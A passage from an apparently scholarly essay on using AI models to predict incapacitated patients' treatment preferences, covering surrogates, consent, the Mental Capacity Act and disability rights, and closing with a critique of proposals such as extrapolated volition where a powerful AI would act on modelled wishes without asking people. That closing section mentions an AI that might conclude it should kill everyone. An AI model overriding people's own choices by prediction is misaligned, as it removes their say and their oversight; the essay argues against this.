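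Nine of the 40 studies also found benefits for a few surrogates, mainly satisfaction and a sense of having supported the patient. A predictor that took over the decision could remove these benefits as well as the distress.

It is uncertain how much of the distress comes from deciding. A daughter whose mother is dying in intensive care will suffer whether or not anyone asks her to choose, and Wendler and Rid could not always separate the effect of the decision from that of grief. Most studies questioned surrogates long after the event, and 18 of the 40 had a response rate below 50% or did not report one.

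Surrogates often told researchers that knowing which treatment the patient would want made the decision easier to bear. This is the main reason to hope that a predictor would help them, but the knowledge they described was mostly different from a prediction. Mr. H's wife, for example, could pass on a refusal she had heard from him. If a model predicts an 80% chance that Ms. P would refuse dialysis, her children still have to decide whether to believe it and whether 80% is enough.

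Wendler hopes a prediction could serve as a "soft default", which surrogates would follow unless they felt strongly that it was wrong. They could then feel that they had protected the patient without having chosen her death. Teva Brender, a junior doctor on the same podcast, doubted that a prediction would comfort anyone without an explanation of how it was reached. Both views are plausible, and nobody has tested either on families facing a real decision. *Care intervention on psychological outcomes among patients admitted to intensive care unit* describes a review of 13 randomised trials of other kinds of support for surrogates, including ethics and palliative care consultations. The review found no consistent reduction in depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress.

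### Four roles for a predictor

A hospital could give a predictor very different amounts of authority. The table shows how responsibility would most naturally fall under four arrangements.

| Role | Who is responsible | Who may overrule the prediction | If surrogate and predictor disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to the surrogate | The surrogate, with the doctors | The surrogate | The surrogate decides, and doctors may ask for reasons |
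| Replacement of the surrogate | The hospital and the doctors who act on the prediction | Doctors or a court | The prediction prevails unless relatives can persuade them |
| Use only if the patient opted in | The surrogate, within the patient's instructions | Whoever the patient allowed to | The patient's instructions settle it, or the surrogate does if they are silent |
| Use for patients who have nobody | A doctor, guardian or committee | The same person or body | There is no surrogate, so an outside advocate would have to object |

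Earp and colleagues defend using a predictor as evidence for relatives and doctors, and they want hospital policies to keep those people responsible for the decision. They think families should be free to ignore the prediction or never see it. If the patient is known to have wanted a predictor, they think the default should be to use it, though its output would still be one source of evidence among others. They also suggest that a predictor could support an adult child who has always deferred to a domineering parent and now has to decide for that parent.

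Earp and colleagues do not propose replacing human decision-makers with a predictor, but Riddle, one of their critics, thinks their reasoning leads to that. On Riddle's view, if a predictor is valuable because people panic and reason badly under stress, it can deliver that value only by taking people out of the decision. Earp and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, since a predictor could improve decisions somewhat while people stay in charge. They are right that this is possible, but the more a predictor outperforms relatives, the more accuracy is lost when relatives depart from it, and the harder it becomes to defend letting them do so on grounds of accuracy alone. The better defence is that many patients want their relatives to decide.

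That defence fails for a patient who wants the opposite. Suppose Ms. P had written that doctors should follow a predictor unless her children knew of something she had said since its last update. The predictor's authority would then come from her, as a chosen friend's would, whether or not it was more accurate than her children. But she would have had to put this in writing, which few people do.

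### When the surrogate and the predictor disagree

Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues imagine a case in which a personal predictor recommends dialysis for Ms. P, but her family thinks she would not benefit from it. The family has watched her decline in ways that her old Facebook posts do not show, and knows that she always acted happy for her friends. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues fear that the prediction would override the family's view anyway. American courts rank substituted judgment above best interests, so doctors might feel legally bound to treat the prediction as her choice. A direct answer also appeals strongly to people struggling with a painful decision.

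Making the predictor optional only partly solves the problem. Relatives cannot forget a prediction once they have seen it, and if they decline to look, others may suspect them of hiding something. Earp and colleagues reply that families who disagree with doctors already have to give reasons. But doctors can weigh a daughter's account against their own impressions, whereas they and the daughter may both be unable to tell how the predictor arrived at a figure of 85%.

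Earp and colleagues also see a benefit when a surrogate disagrees with the predictor. If she has to explain why, she may realise that she is acting on her own emotional needs, financial interests or values, and others may notice it too. Earp and colleagues admit that having to explain could add to her stress.

Disagreement with a predictor would be a very unreliable sign of a surrogate's self-interest. Suppose that, on yes-or-no questions, a surrogate is right 68% of the time and a predictor 80%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree in about 39% of cases even if every surrogate sincerely tries to work out what the patient wants, and the surrogate will be right in about a third of those disagreements. If five surrogates in every hundred acted purely out of self-interest and always contradicted the predictor, they would account for only about one disagreement in eight,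 and the rest would involve honest surrogates. Checking disagreements would also miss any selfish surrogate who agreed with the prediction.

Disagreement between relatives and a predictor is even harder to interpret when patients give their relatives leeway. A patient who would let her family depart from a preference she had stated would presumably also let them depart from a model's estimate of it. Her son might accept that she would probably choose dialysis and still refuse it on her behalf, because she had told him to do what he thought was right. Strictly, this would be a failure of substituted judgment, but he would not be betraying her.

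The fear of pressure from a predictor's number seems weightier than the benefit of hearing a surrogate's reasons, since doctors can get most of that benefit by asking her without a predictor. One precaution would be to ask relatives what they think the patient would want, and why, before showing them a prediction. The doctors would then have an account that the number had not influenced, and could discuss both. A hurried team could still go straight to the number.

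### What doctors expect

Doctors share some of these worries. For *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (2024), Benzinger, Epping and colleagues surveyed 200 anaesthetists and 200 specialists in internal medicine in Germany. The doctors imagined a program in their hospital's information system that predicted patients' preferences from their medical records when there was no valid directive and the patient's wishes were largely unknown. Most were wary of the idea, though they did not reject it.

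In written comments, the most common fear, raised by 146 doctors, was that decisions would become less human. Fifty-five feared that colleagues, especially inexperienced ones, would rely on the program too much, and 46 mentioned wrong predictions. One doctor thought that people would hold the program responsible and stop thinking for themselves. Another pointed out that healthy people often cannot imagine living with a disability that disabled people find bearable, so a model trained on healthy people's answers could discriminate against disabled patients.

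Doctors most often hoped that a predictor would make decisions faster (122 doctors), followed by more objective (88). Speed helps in an emergency, but it can also work against patients. Some doctors valued ethics consultations because they make staff and family stop and consider whether the treatment is good and whether the patient would want it. Doctors in the survey generally thought better of these consultations than of the predictor, and 91.8% of those without access to them wanted it. The respondents were younger and more often male than German doctors in these specialties. None had used a real predictor, so their views may change with experience.

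### Whose data and whose tool

A personal predictor needs access to the patient's records. Earp and colleagues say that, ideally, she would give separate permission for each type of data while she still has capacity. If nobody asked her, a surrogate could consent, or the model could use only what she had made public, which would probably make it less accurate. Running an open-source model on the hospital's own computers would avoid sending her messages to an outside company.

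A surrogate who decides whether the model may read Ms. P's emails has a conflict of interest, because the model's prediction may contradict the surrogate's own view. A son who wants treatment to stop could withhold the messages in which she sounded hopeful, and nobody else might know they existed. The patient can avoid this conflict by giving permission in advance. Her permission should also cover how her doctors may use the prediction, because she might let a model read her emails without wanting her doctors to follow its prediction.

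Whoever controls a predictor could bias it, even if it runs on local computers. On GeriPal, co-host Eric Widera said that surrogates are valuable partly because they are independent of the institution that profits from the care. A hospital could adjust a predictor to favour whatever earns or saves it money. Wendler called this his biggest worry about predictors, and joked about a hospital whose incapacitated patients all turned out to want expensive back surgery and never a long stay in intensive care. An insurer would have a similar motive to favour refusals of costly treatment. Blumenthal-Barby was more optimistic because regulators were developing rules to make developers more transparent.

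Transparency about the model would not be enough, because a hospital can bias decisions even with an unbiased model. Brender asked whether doctors would consult a predictor only when they disliked the family's answer. Suppose 30 of 100 patients would want dialysis. Surrogates are right 68% of the time and the predictor 80% of the time, whether or not the patient wants dialysis, and their errors are again independent.

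| Policy | Wrongly treated | Wrongly untreated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the surrogate | 22.4 | 9.6 | 68% |
| Follow the predictor for everyone | 14 | 6 | 80% |
| Follow the predictor only when the surrogate asks for dialysis | 4.5 | 13.7 | 82% |

Selective use of the predictor gives the highest accuracy, but it more than doubles the number of patients who go without dialysis they would have wanted, compared with following the predictor for everyone. An auditor who checked only the model or only the overall accuracy would miss this. To detect it, hospitals would have to record every case in which doctors could have consulted the predictor, whether or not they did. Someone independent would then have to compare how often wanted dialysis was withheld with how often unwanted dialysis was given.

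### Patients who have nobody

The case for a predictor is strongest for patients who have no relatives or friends to speak for them. Wendler said hospitals see more and more of these patients. For them, a prediction doesn't displace a relative's or friend's judgment, and it may be the only evidence of what they would want. Earp and colleagues argue that even a model no more accurate than a typical surrogate could greatly improve these patients' care.

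The same patients have the least protection. Only an official or a court can consent to a search of their emails on their behalf, so doctors may have to rely on a population predictor or on public information. Nobody could tell their doctors that a prediction was wrong, and it might suit the hospital's budget without anyone noticing. At present an ethics committee often decides for them, but Widera noted that the committee usually belongs to the hospital too. A predictor could therefore make these decisions better informed without making them more independent. Independence would require the person who weighs the prediction to come from outside the hospital, with access to the patient and her records and the power to refuse.

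## Why patients with capacity are asked and not predicted

The decisions discussed so far concern patients who cannot answer for themselves. Suppose instead that Ms. P's infection clears, she wakes up, and her doctors find that she has capacity to decide about dialysis. They would ask her what she wants, even if they had a predictor with an excellent record. This follows the capacity rule, which allows a prediction to replace a patient's choice only when the patient lacks capacity. Supporters of predictors accept the rule too. Wilkinson and colleagues, for example, hold that an adult with capacity should have her own wishes followed. It is harder to say why the rule holds, and whether it would still hold if predictions became nearly perfect.

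### The rule in English law

In England and Wales, the rule's legal basis is section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Doctors must assume that a patient has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it. They may not treat her as unable to decide until they have tried all practicable steps to help her and failed. The Act's official notes give examples, such as finding surroundings in which she is comfortable or bringing in an expert to help her express her views. Doctors also may not treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise, and the notes recognise a right to make "irrational or eccentric decisions". Others may decide in her best interests only if she lacks capacity. Nothing in the section allows a doctor to choose for a patient because he is sure what she would say.

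According to Jacob and Holland's *Mental Capacity Legislation*, the Act put into statute principles that courts had established over many years. In *Re C* (1994), a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, had gangrene in his foot. A surgeon put his chance of surviving without an amputation at about 15%. C refused the operation. He had delusions about a great career in medicine, but the judge found that he could take in the information about his foot, believe it and weigh it. The judge ordered the hospital not to amputate without C's written consent. C survived the immediate danger with more conservative treatment.

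*Ms B* (2002) concerned a 43-year-old woman, paralysed from the neck down, who asked her hospital to switch off her ventilator. Her doctors had come to know her well and could not bring themselves to do it. The judge found that she had capacity and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully, and awarded her £100 in nominal damages. Ms B moved to another hospital, where doctors stopped the ventilator and she died. Nobody needed a predictor, because she had repeatedly told her doctors what she wanted. The dispute was about who had the authority to decide, and the judge resolved it by determining whether she had capacity.

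### A predictor that is right 99% of the time

Suppose Ms. P's doctor has a predictor that is right 99% of the time about conscious patients with capacity, and it predicts that she would accept dialysis. The dialysis machine is ready and she is awake. May he start the treatment without asking her?

Most people would probably object to predicting what a patient with capacity wants instead of asking, and the obvious reason is that asking is more accurate. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in his 1986 lectures *The Significance of Choice*, calls this the predictive value of choice. Diners order for themselves because they are likely to enjoy what they pick. But when the food is unfamiliar, a diner may get a meal he likes better if a more knowledgeable friend orders for him. The predictive value of a choice therefore depends on how reliable the alternatives are, and it shrinks as predictors improve.

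How strong the case for asking Ms. P is depends on what it means for the predictor to be right. If it is right when it matches the answer she would give, no method can beat asking her, and a doctor who relies on the predictor instead makes about one avoidable mistake in every 100 cases. He should ask, since it takes only a few minutes. But this reason is modest, because a hospital could decide that the time saved over thousands of routine questions was worth a few mistakes.

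Accuracy is a good reason to ask patients when predictions are poor, but it cannot explain why a patient's answer should prevail over a better prediction. If a prediction is right when it matches the patient's settled view, the predictor might be more accurate than she is. Suppose, as in an earlier illustration, that patients depart from their settled views in 15% of their answers. On a yes-or-no question, and with independent errors, patients would contradict the predictor in about 16 cases out of 100, and the predictor would be right about their settled view in about 15 of the 16. A doctor who cared only about accuracy would then have to ignore what those patients told him. By the same reasoning, Ms B's hospital could have kept her on the ventilator because a model estimated that she did not really want to die. At most, a surprising answer would justify telling the patient that it was surprising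 and asking her again.

Ms. P may not have a preference yet. She has never thought seriously about dialysis, and may form a view only as she talks to her doctor, learns that some patients have it at home, and asks whether she could still travel. Wilkinson and colleagues mention the related criticism that people's preferences often develop in response to their situation, and that some values may form during the encounter between a particular patient and her doctor.

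Even if a sufficiently good predictor could forecast how that conversation would end, relying on it would mean that Ms. P started a demanding treatment without having considered what it involves or why she should put up with it. This is a strong reason to ask patients about new and difficult decisions. It is much weaker for a patient who has thought about a treatment for years and made up his mind, so it explains the rule only in some cases.

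### Choosing badly or out of character

Patients with capacity may also make choices that do not suit their values, and they would lose something if they could not. Wilkinson and colleagues report the view that people have a "right to be wrong", as long as they are well informed and have thought about the decision. A predictor would probably make more errors about patients who have changed their minds or are about to surprise their families, and those patients have the most use for this right. If designers follow Earp and colleagues and aim to predict the choice that best fits the patient's values, the model will miss some out-of-character choices even when it works as intended.

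That explains what is wrong in the one case in 100 where the prediction fails. The other 99 patients got what they would have chosen, so it is less clear what they lost. John Locke described a similar case in the seventeenth century, in which a man wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see. He is glad to stay, but he is not free to leave. A doctor who acts on a correct prediction instead of asking takes away an option that the patient would not have used. Some people will think this is no loss, while others will think it matters that the patient had no chance to refuse.

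Some choices also have value because they express something about the person who makes them. Scanlon calls this demonstrative value. He wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would be better at picking something she likes, because the present means more if it reflects his thoughts about her. He cares even more about choosing where he works and how he lives. A patient's decision to come off a ventilator, or to endure it for her children's sake, can have this kind of meaning. The decision would lose some of that meaning if she later learned that a computer had made it, even if she agreed with every step.

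There is some evidence that ordinary people see consent as more than a sign of someone's deeper values. The summary of an Oxford talk, *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, describes studies in which people viewed consent as valid if the person was capable of making autonomous decisions, even if the decision in question was neither rational nor authentic. But the participants were judging consent that someone had given, so the studies don't show what they would think of a doctor who predicted consent instead of asking for it.

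### Consent as permission

Consent also changes what a doctor is permitted to do. Inserting a dialysis line into a conscious woman is normally an assault unless she has agreed to it. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) describes consent as a normative power, meaning the power to change other people's rights and duties, and notes that such a power has its usual effect only when someone exercises it. Buchanan and Brock, as Funer and Hempeler quote them, likewise call a competent person's informed consent "an act of will".

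On this explanation, the accuracy of the prediction doesn't matter. If Ms. P's doctor connects 100 conscious patients to dialysis machines based on predictions alone, he lacks permission in all 100 cases, including the 99 in which the patient would have given it. Owens (2011), in *The Possibility of Consent*, offers a reason to care about permission even in those 99 cases. He argues that people have an interest in controlling their own and other people's rights and obligations, separate from their interest in controlling what happens. A woman who would gladly lend her car may still want nobody to have the right to take it until she says so.

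The need for permission explains less well why a doctor must ask before withholding treatment. Suppose the model predicts that Ms. P would refuse dialysis, and the doctor never mentions it. He has not touched her, so there is nothing for her to permit. Walker (2020), in *Value of choice*, points out that choosing and consenting differ in this way, since a patient who chooses to go without treatment usually doesn't need to consent to anything. Yet letting her die of kidney failure without asking her, even if the prediction is correct, seems at least as bad as treating her on a correct prediction without asking. One could answer that her doctor has a duty to offer treatment, and that only she can release him from it. This would extend the explanation to refusals, because a release, like permission, is something the patient has to give.

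### What being asked shows about a patient's standing

Scanlon's third kind of value, symbolic value, covers both cases. If normally only incompetent people have a certain kind of decision made for them, someone who does not get to make it herself may reasonably conclude that others think her incompetent. Scanlon says he might order his own dinner, even if his friends would order a better one, to avoid publicly admitting that he knows little about food.

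Walker applies this to medicine and argues that the opportunity to choose is often what matters, whether or not the patient takes it. A doctor who decides without asking the patient treats her as less competent or less important than other people. If she is competent, this is demeaning even when he picks the option she wanted. This explanation fits the 99% case well. Ms. P could learn that the prediction was correct and still be offended that her doctor consulted a computer when she was awake and he could have asked her.

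Whether it is demeaning not to ask a patient depends on what other patients can expect. If a hospital predicted everyone's choices, no patient could complain that it had singled her out. Patients as a group might still feel that their doctors no longer treated them as equals, but that feeling might fade in a society long used to prediction. Custom would not remove the need for permission in the same way, although it can affect what patients have to do to give it, as when a patient holds out her arm for a blood test.

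Custom also bears on the scope of the capacity rule, which is most plausible for decisions that people expect to make for themselves. Whether to spend one's life on dialysis is clearly one of them. But doctors don't ask a patient which of two nearly identical antibiotics she would like, and a nurse who has looked after a man for weeks may move his pillow without asking. Scanlon observes that moral argument usually relies on rough, shared estimates of how much different choices matter, even though individuals may disagree with them. People attach great importance to choosing whom they live with, for example, and little to choosing what strangers wear.

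### Hypothetical consent

A doctor who did not ask Ms. P might defend himself by saying that she would have agreed. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and the best-known objection to it comes from political theory. John Rawls had asked which principles of justice people would agree to if they did not know their own talents and tastes. In *The Original Position* (1973), Ronald Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker form of an actual one.

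In his example, poker players discover halfway through a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but another refuses because he is about to win. He would certainly have agreed to throw in such a hand if someone had proposed it before the game, but he made no such agreement, so he is not bound by it. Any good case for throwing in the hand must be that doing so is fair, and the hypothetical agreement adds nothing to that case.

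Dworkin makes an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If there is every reason to think that the man would agree to a transfusion, that helps to justify giving him one, even if he later converts to a religion that forbids transfusions and condemns the doctor. Dworkin reasons that the man has lost nothing by not being consulted, because he would have consented. But by that reasoning, a doctor who correctly predicted a conscious patient's consent could also skip asking her, because she too would have lost nothing. The bleeding man's case is surely different because the doctor had no chance to ask him.

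Enoch argues that whether hypothetical consent can replace actual consent depends on why actual consent matters. Water that would have been available under other conditions doesn't help someone who is thirsty. But consent has more than one purpose. It protects what Enoch calls nonalienation, which is close to authenticity, and sovereignty, a person's final say. He thinks hypothetical consent can sometimes serve nonalienation but never sovereignty.

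He separates the two values with an example. His daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt at dinner. No deep commitment of his is at stake, but how much salt he eats is his decision, and her refusal fails to respect that, even if he would have agreed with her in a more thoughtful mood. With medical treatment, both values are usually involved. If Ms. P's doctor acts on a correct prediction while she is awake, the doctor takes a decision that was hers to make, even though the treatment may be what her values require.

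To show that hypothetical consent matters, Enoch compares unconscious patients who need blood. One would have accepted it, while another belongs to a religion that forbids it and would have refused. Neither is consenting, and both may have equally good reasons to go on living, yet giving blood to the second patient is clearly more troubling. A critic could say that her faith explains why it is more troubling, and that her hypothetical refusal is only a consequence of that faith. Enoch replies that the doctor need not care which faith she holds or whether it is true. Many different convictions could have led her to refuse, and their common feature is that they are hers and she would have acted on them.

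Like Earp and colleagues, Enoch thinks doctors may treat an unconscious patient who would have refused only because he is afraid of needles. But Enoch is unsure about a devout man who would have asked for blood against his beliefs because he feared death. If that man is conscious and asks for blood, Enoch thinks he should get it. If he is unconscious, the choice he would have made conflicts with his commitments. Enoch's account therefore supports using predictions for unconscious patients but doesn't settle what to predict.

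### Why prediction is acceptable as a fallback

These explanations lead to different conclusions about a conscious patient, but most of them don't apply, or apply differently, when a patient can't be asked. A doctor might treat 100 patients after predicting that each would accept treatment, and be right about 99 of them.

| Reason for asking | Which of the 100 could complain if they were conscious? | Does it still count against prediction if they cannot answer? |
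|---|---|---|
| Asking is more accurate | The one who would have refused | No, since prediction may be the most accurate method left |
| Preferences form while deciding | Those who had not made up their minds | No, though the prediction is then less certain to describe a real preference |
| People may choose badly or out of character | The one who would have refused, and perhaps all of them | Only if they exercised the right in advance, for instance in a directive |
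| Consent gives permission | All of them | No, but the doctor needs another justification for treating them |
| Being asked shows equal standing | All of them, if other patients are asked | No, since an unconscious patient has no choice that others would expect her to make |

A doctor who predicts an unconscious patient's choice does not take away her sovereignty, because she cannot exercise it at the time. He can still serve authenticity by choosing in line with her values, and a good prediction helps him do so. Makins (2023) argues that people who choose on a patient's behalf can respect her autonomy if her values and preferences guide them. The capacity rule therefore has a principled basis. Consent protects both sovereignty and authenticity, and prediction can serve only authenticity, so it becomes acceptable when the patient cannot decide for herself.

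The explanation is weakest for Schwan's borderline patients, who may still have some claim to decide. Hospitals may need a yes-or-no rule about capacity, because staff have to know whose answer counts, but the rule is easiest to defend for patients who clearly have or clearly lack capacity.

### Emergencies and patients who will recover

In an emergency, doctors may give an unconscious patient the treatment she immediately needs without first working out her preferences, unless they know that she has refused it. One reason is that most people want to live. Another, which connects with the capacity rule, is that treatment usually lets her make the decision herself later, which she can't do if she dies. A patient who wakes up on a ventilator can ask her doctors to stop it, as Ms B did.

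When a decision can wait until the patient regains capacity, doctors should generally wait. Section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act requires the decision-maker to consider whether the patient is likely to regain capacity, and when. In the Canadian case *Marshall v Curry* (1933), a surgeon repairing a hernia found a diseased testicle and removed it. The court held that he had acted properly, because the testicle endangered the patient's health and life and putting off the removal would have been unreasonable. In another Canadian case, *Murray v McMurchy* (1949), a surgeon performing a caesarean section found fibroids in the woman's womb and tied her fallopian tubes to spare her the risks of another pregnancy. The court held him liable. Tying her tubes was not urgent, and she could have decided for herself once she woke up.

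Both patients were unconscious, so incapacity alone cannot explain the difference. Even a 99% prediction that the woman would agree should not have changed the outcome. If accuracy were the only reason to ask, the surgeon could have defended going ahead on the grounds that it spared her a second operation. But if the decision was hers, it remained hers during the few hours she was unconscious. The capacity rule should therefore specify that incapacity justifies relying on a prediction only when the decision cannot reasonably wait until the patient can make it.

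For Ms. P in intensive care, this might favour a few days of dialysis even if a predictor gave only a 30% chance that she would want it permanently. If her doctors expected her to become lucid within the week, she would receive a few days of treatment that she would probably have declined, so that she could decide for herself. If they thought she would almost certainly never regain capacity, they would be using the same argument as an excuse to postpone a hard decision.

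Some patients are lucid in the morning and confused by evening. The doctor should ask such a patient in the morning and can usually rely on her answer later in the day, because she made the decision and did not withdraw it while she had capacity. The duty to take all practicable steps to help her decide also counts against testing her capacity when she is most confused. A predictor could do real harm if staff used it instead of coming back when she is lucid.

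Walker warns that it can be demeaning to help only some patients decide, or to require older people to prove how much they understand when younger people don't have to. He thinks that if patients in general may stay at home despite the risk, old people with declining abilities should have the same opportunity. This is compatible with distinguishing between patients who have capacity and those who lack it, since Walker agrees that it is not normally demeaning to treat someone as unable to do what she really cannot do. But it does mean that an assessor should have a reason other than age for doubting a patient's capacity.

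### Older children

Young people are the clearest exception to the rule in practice. Wilkinson and colleagues note that courts have sometimes overridden young people's refusals of life-saving treatment even after finding that they had capacity. A court would not do this to an adult who understood the decision equally well. The usual reasons are that the harm would be grave and permanent, and that the patient has had little time to develop settled values.

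A prediction that the young person will later be glad to have been overruled cannot by itself justify overruling her. If a model showed that 95% of patients like her were glad that a court had overruled them, the judge would have some reason to overrule her too. But many adults who refuse treatment might also be glad later to have been overruled, and doctors may not overrule them for that reason. The prediction can matter only if there is already some other reason, such as immaturity, for giving the young person's choice less than full authority.

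Wilkinson and colleagues add that overruling her is easier to justify for a single treatment that she would reluctantly accept than for months of treatment under restraint or sedation. Her resistance therefore matters even where the law does not treat her refusal as final.

### Patients who hand over the decision

A patient with capacity may not want to decide. Walker describes a man who discusses his treatment with his adult daughter, says he does not know what to do, and asks her to choose. She decides against any active treatment. If choice is valuable because it lets people shape their own lives, it is doubtful that this man did so, especially if he did not fully understand the risks. But nothing has gone wrong if choice is valuable because it recognises people as entitled to choose, since he had the opportunity and gave it to his daughter.

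A patient with capacity could presumably also delegate a decision to a predictor. Ms. P, awake and tired of decisions, might tell her doctor to do whatever the model predicts she would want. The capacity rule permits him to follow that instruction because she chose to rely on the prediction. But he has to hear it from her, and could not infer it from another prediction, however confident, that she would be happy to let the model decide.

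A waiver should also be easy to withdraw, and the doctor should check again if the decision becomes much graver. A patient who doesn't want to discuss her medication has not necessarily agreed to let a model decide whether she lives. Some patients also hand over decisions because they feel ill, rushed or intimidated. If a doctor offers a predictor as the quick option, he may get many waivers that result more from how he offered it than from what his patients want.

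Patients can use a predictor to help them think and still make the decision themselves. The prototype from NUS Medicine is partly meant for this, since people may know what matters to them but find it hard to apply that to complicated medical information. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a more ambitious idea, the digital life model, which would simulate how a person's outlook might change after different decisions. It would combine a model of the person's present values with data on how similar people expected to feel in comparable situations and how they actually felt. Such a model could address a real weakness of asking patients, since people often mispredict how they will react to a new condition. But it would be very hard to validate, and its proposers suggest testing it on less serious decisions first.

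Using either tool is consistent with the capacity rule, provided that the patient gives the final answer. If she refuses dialysis and the model predicts that in a year she would be glad of it, the prediction is worth her considering. She may change her mind, or she may think that the prediction describes somebody she does not want to become. Her doctor could reasonably ask her which it is, but he would go too far if he made her rebut the prediction before he accepted her refusal.

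### The challenge from disability rights

The capacity rule protects people who pass a test of capacity but allows others to have decisions made for them. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) challenges that division by requiring states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and to give them access to the support they may need to exercise it. The committee that monitors the convention interpreted this in its first General Comment (2014) to mean that states must replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making. In the committee's view, weaker decision-making skills never justify taking away a person's legal right to decide.

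Supported decision-making can mean simpler explanations, more time, help with communication, or a trusted person who explains the options and conveys the patient's answer. The English Act already requires such help, but allows someone else to decide for the patient if it fails. The committee objects to this exception, arguing that capacity tests are unfair to disabled people and that those who use them claim to assess the workings of another person's mind more reliably than anyone can. The Irish study described earlier gives some support to the second complaint, because its results depended heavily on the standard the researchers applied.

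The most obvious reply is that some people cannot express any will, however much support they have. The General Comment accepts this, and says that if significant efforts have failed to establish what a person wants, states should rely on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences instead of her best interests. For a patient in a coma, this is hard to distinguish from substituted judgment, and a personal predictor could be one way to reach that interpretation. The committee has changed the standard and the name, but someone else still decides what happens to the patient.

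The dispute is more serious for patients who do express a will. A delirious man tries to pull out his breathing tube, although he told his wife that morning that he wanted every chance to live. On the committee's approach, his supporters could say that the morning's statement is the better interpretation of what he wants. They would still be overriding what he is now trying to do, and would need a reason to prefer the earlier statement. The natural reason is that he understood his situation then and does not now, which reintroduces something very like a test of capacity. *Reversing Hard Won Victories in the Name of Human Rights* (Freeman et al., 2015) argues that the General Comment could deprive people with mental disabilities of some of the protections they most need, including access to treatment. Canada and Australia have declared that they read Article 12 as allowing substitute decision-making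 in some circumstances, and the committee's comments do not bind states as the convention does.

*Re C* also supports capacity tests. A man with schizophrenia and obvious delusions kept his foot because a judge asked whether he could make this particular decision, rather than assuming from his diagnosis that he couldn't. A good test can protect disabled people against the prejudice that worries the committee, but only if assessors apply it honestly and have first tried to help the person decide.

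It seems right to keep a last resort for people whom support cannot help, and to accept the committee's point that hospitals use it too early. This would make the capacity rule stricter. After an assessor found that a patient lacked capacity, a doctor would still have to show that nobody could find out from her what she wanted, even with time and the right help, before using a predictor.

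## Whether the capacity rule extends to decisions about humanity's future

If Ms. P is awake and has capacity, her doctors may not act on a prediction of her choice instead of asking her. Some philosophers and AI researchers have made proposals that might replace asking with prediction for most of humanity. The proposals concern civilizational choices, which are decisions that would shape humanity's long-term future and be hard to reverse, such as which goals to give an AI system far more capable than people. In some versions, a computer would work out what people would want after more thought, without asking them.

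### How the proposals treat people's wishes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says that his volition is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The paper proposes extending this idea to everyone. A very powerful AI system would model each person's "extrapolated volition", meaning what they would want if they knew more, had more time and ability to think, had more of the character they wish they had, and had spent longer growing up alongside others. The system would act only where it could predict these wishes confidently and they broadly agreed.

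The system would weigh wishes by their strength and clarity as well as by how many people held them, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, confused wish of 60%. It would also need more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to prevent one.

This system would model living people without asking them to approve the result, though Yudkowsky expects direct voting to take over once people are wise enough for their votes to match their volitions. He also considers appointing a Last Judge, one broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. The text is provisional, and he wrote that he might abandon the idea the following year.

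In a 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made this proposal his main example of indirect normativity, in which designers give an AI a method for finding out which values to follow instead of writing particular values into it. Bostrom argues that every past age held moral beliefs that now look terrible, and that ours probably makes moral mistakes too, so an AI built with our present beliefs could make those mistakes permanent. He thinks people should defer to a superintelligent system where they can, because its beliefs would more often be true.

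Some forms of indirect normativity would not model people's wishes. An AI told to do whatever is morally right might conclude that it should maximize pleasure, and that it should kill everyone because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently. Bostrom would rather keep at least our galaxy for people and animals. He lists human review of an AI's plans as a separate design choice, which designers could add to any of these schemes.

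The long reflection depends on real people. It is part of a three-phase strategy for humanity that the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in his book *The Precipice*, which *What is existential security* quotes. Humanity would first reach and maintain a low risk of any catastrophe that would destroy its potential, then undertake the long reflection, and only then set about achieving that potential. In the passage that opens *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord says that once the risk was low, people would have time to consider what they truly desire. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested in interviews that ten billion people might debate for ten thousand years while keeping as many options open as possible. AI systems could supply arguments, but people would make the judgements, at least at first. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell an AI to find out what is right and then do it.

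| Proposal | How it would find out what people want | What people alive today would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated volition | By modelling them | Possibly a yes or no from one judge, with direct votes later |
| An AI told to do what is morally right | It would not need to | Nothing, unless the designers added a review |
| Long reflection | By letting people debate for a very long time | Whether and how to begin |

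### The argument from medicine

Clinical ethicists often ask "What would they say, if we could talk to them right now?", as Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025), in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, observe. The question makes sense at the bedside because the patient cannot answer. But someone could ask most of the people whom an AI would model for extrapolated volition. This suggests an argument against the proposal:

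1. A prediction may replace a person's choice only if the person lacks capacity.
2. Most living adults have capacity.
3. A model of their wishes may therefore not replace asking them, including about humanity's future.

No author seems to have made this comparison in print, and none of the ethicists discussed so far has endorsed extending the medical rule in this way.

Yudkowsky accepts something like the first step when humans deal with each other. He says a helpful person should not go beyond the point where a friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should go no further. In *What I Think, If Not Why* he adds that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. But he does not apply this rule to a superhuman AI. If a genie warned Fred that his wish was deadly and then granted it because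 Fred insisted, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference between that and shooting Fred.

He favours restraint because people extrapolate badly and are too eager to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. Neither reason would apply to an accurate predictor with no urge to interfere. But accuracy was only one of the reasons for asking Ms. P. If asking is also a way to get someone's permission and recognise their standing, consulting an excellent model of humanity instead would do neither.

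### One share in a joint decision

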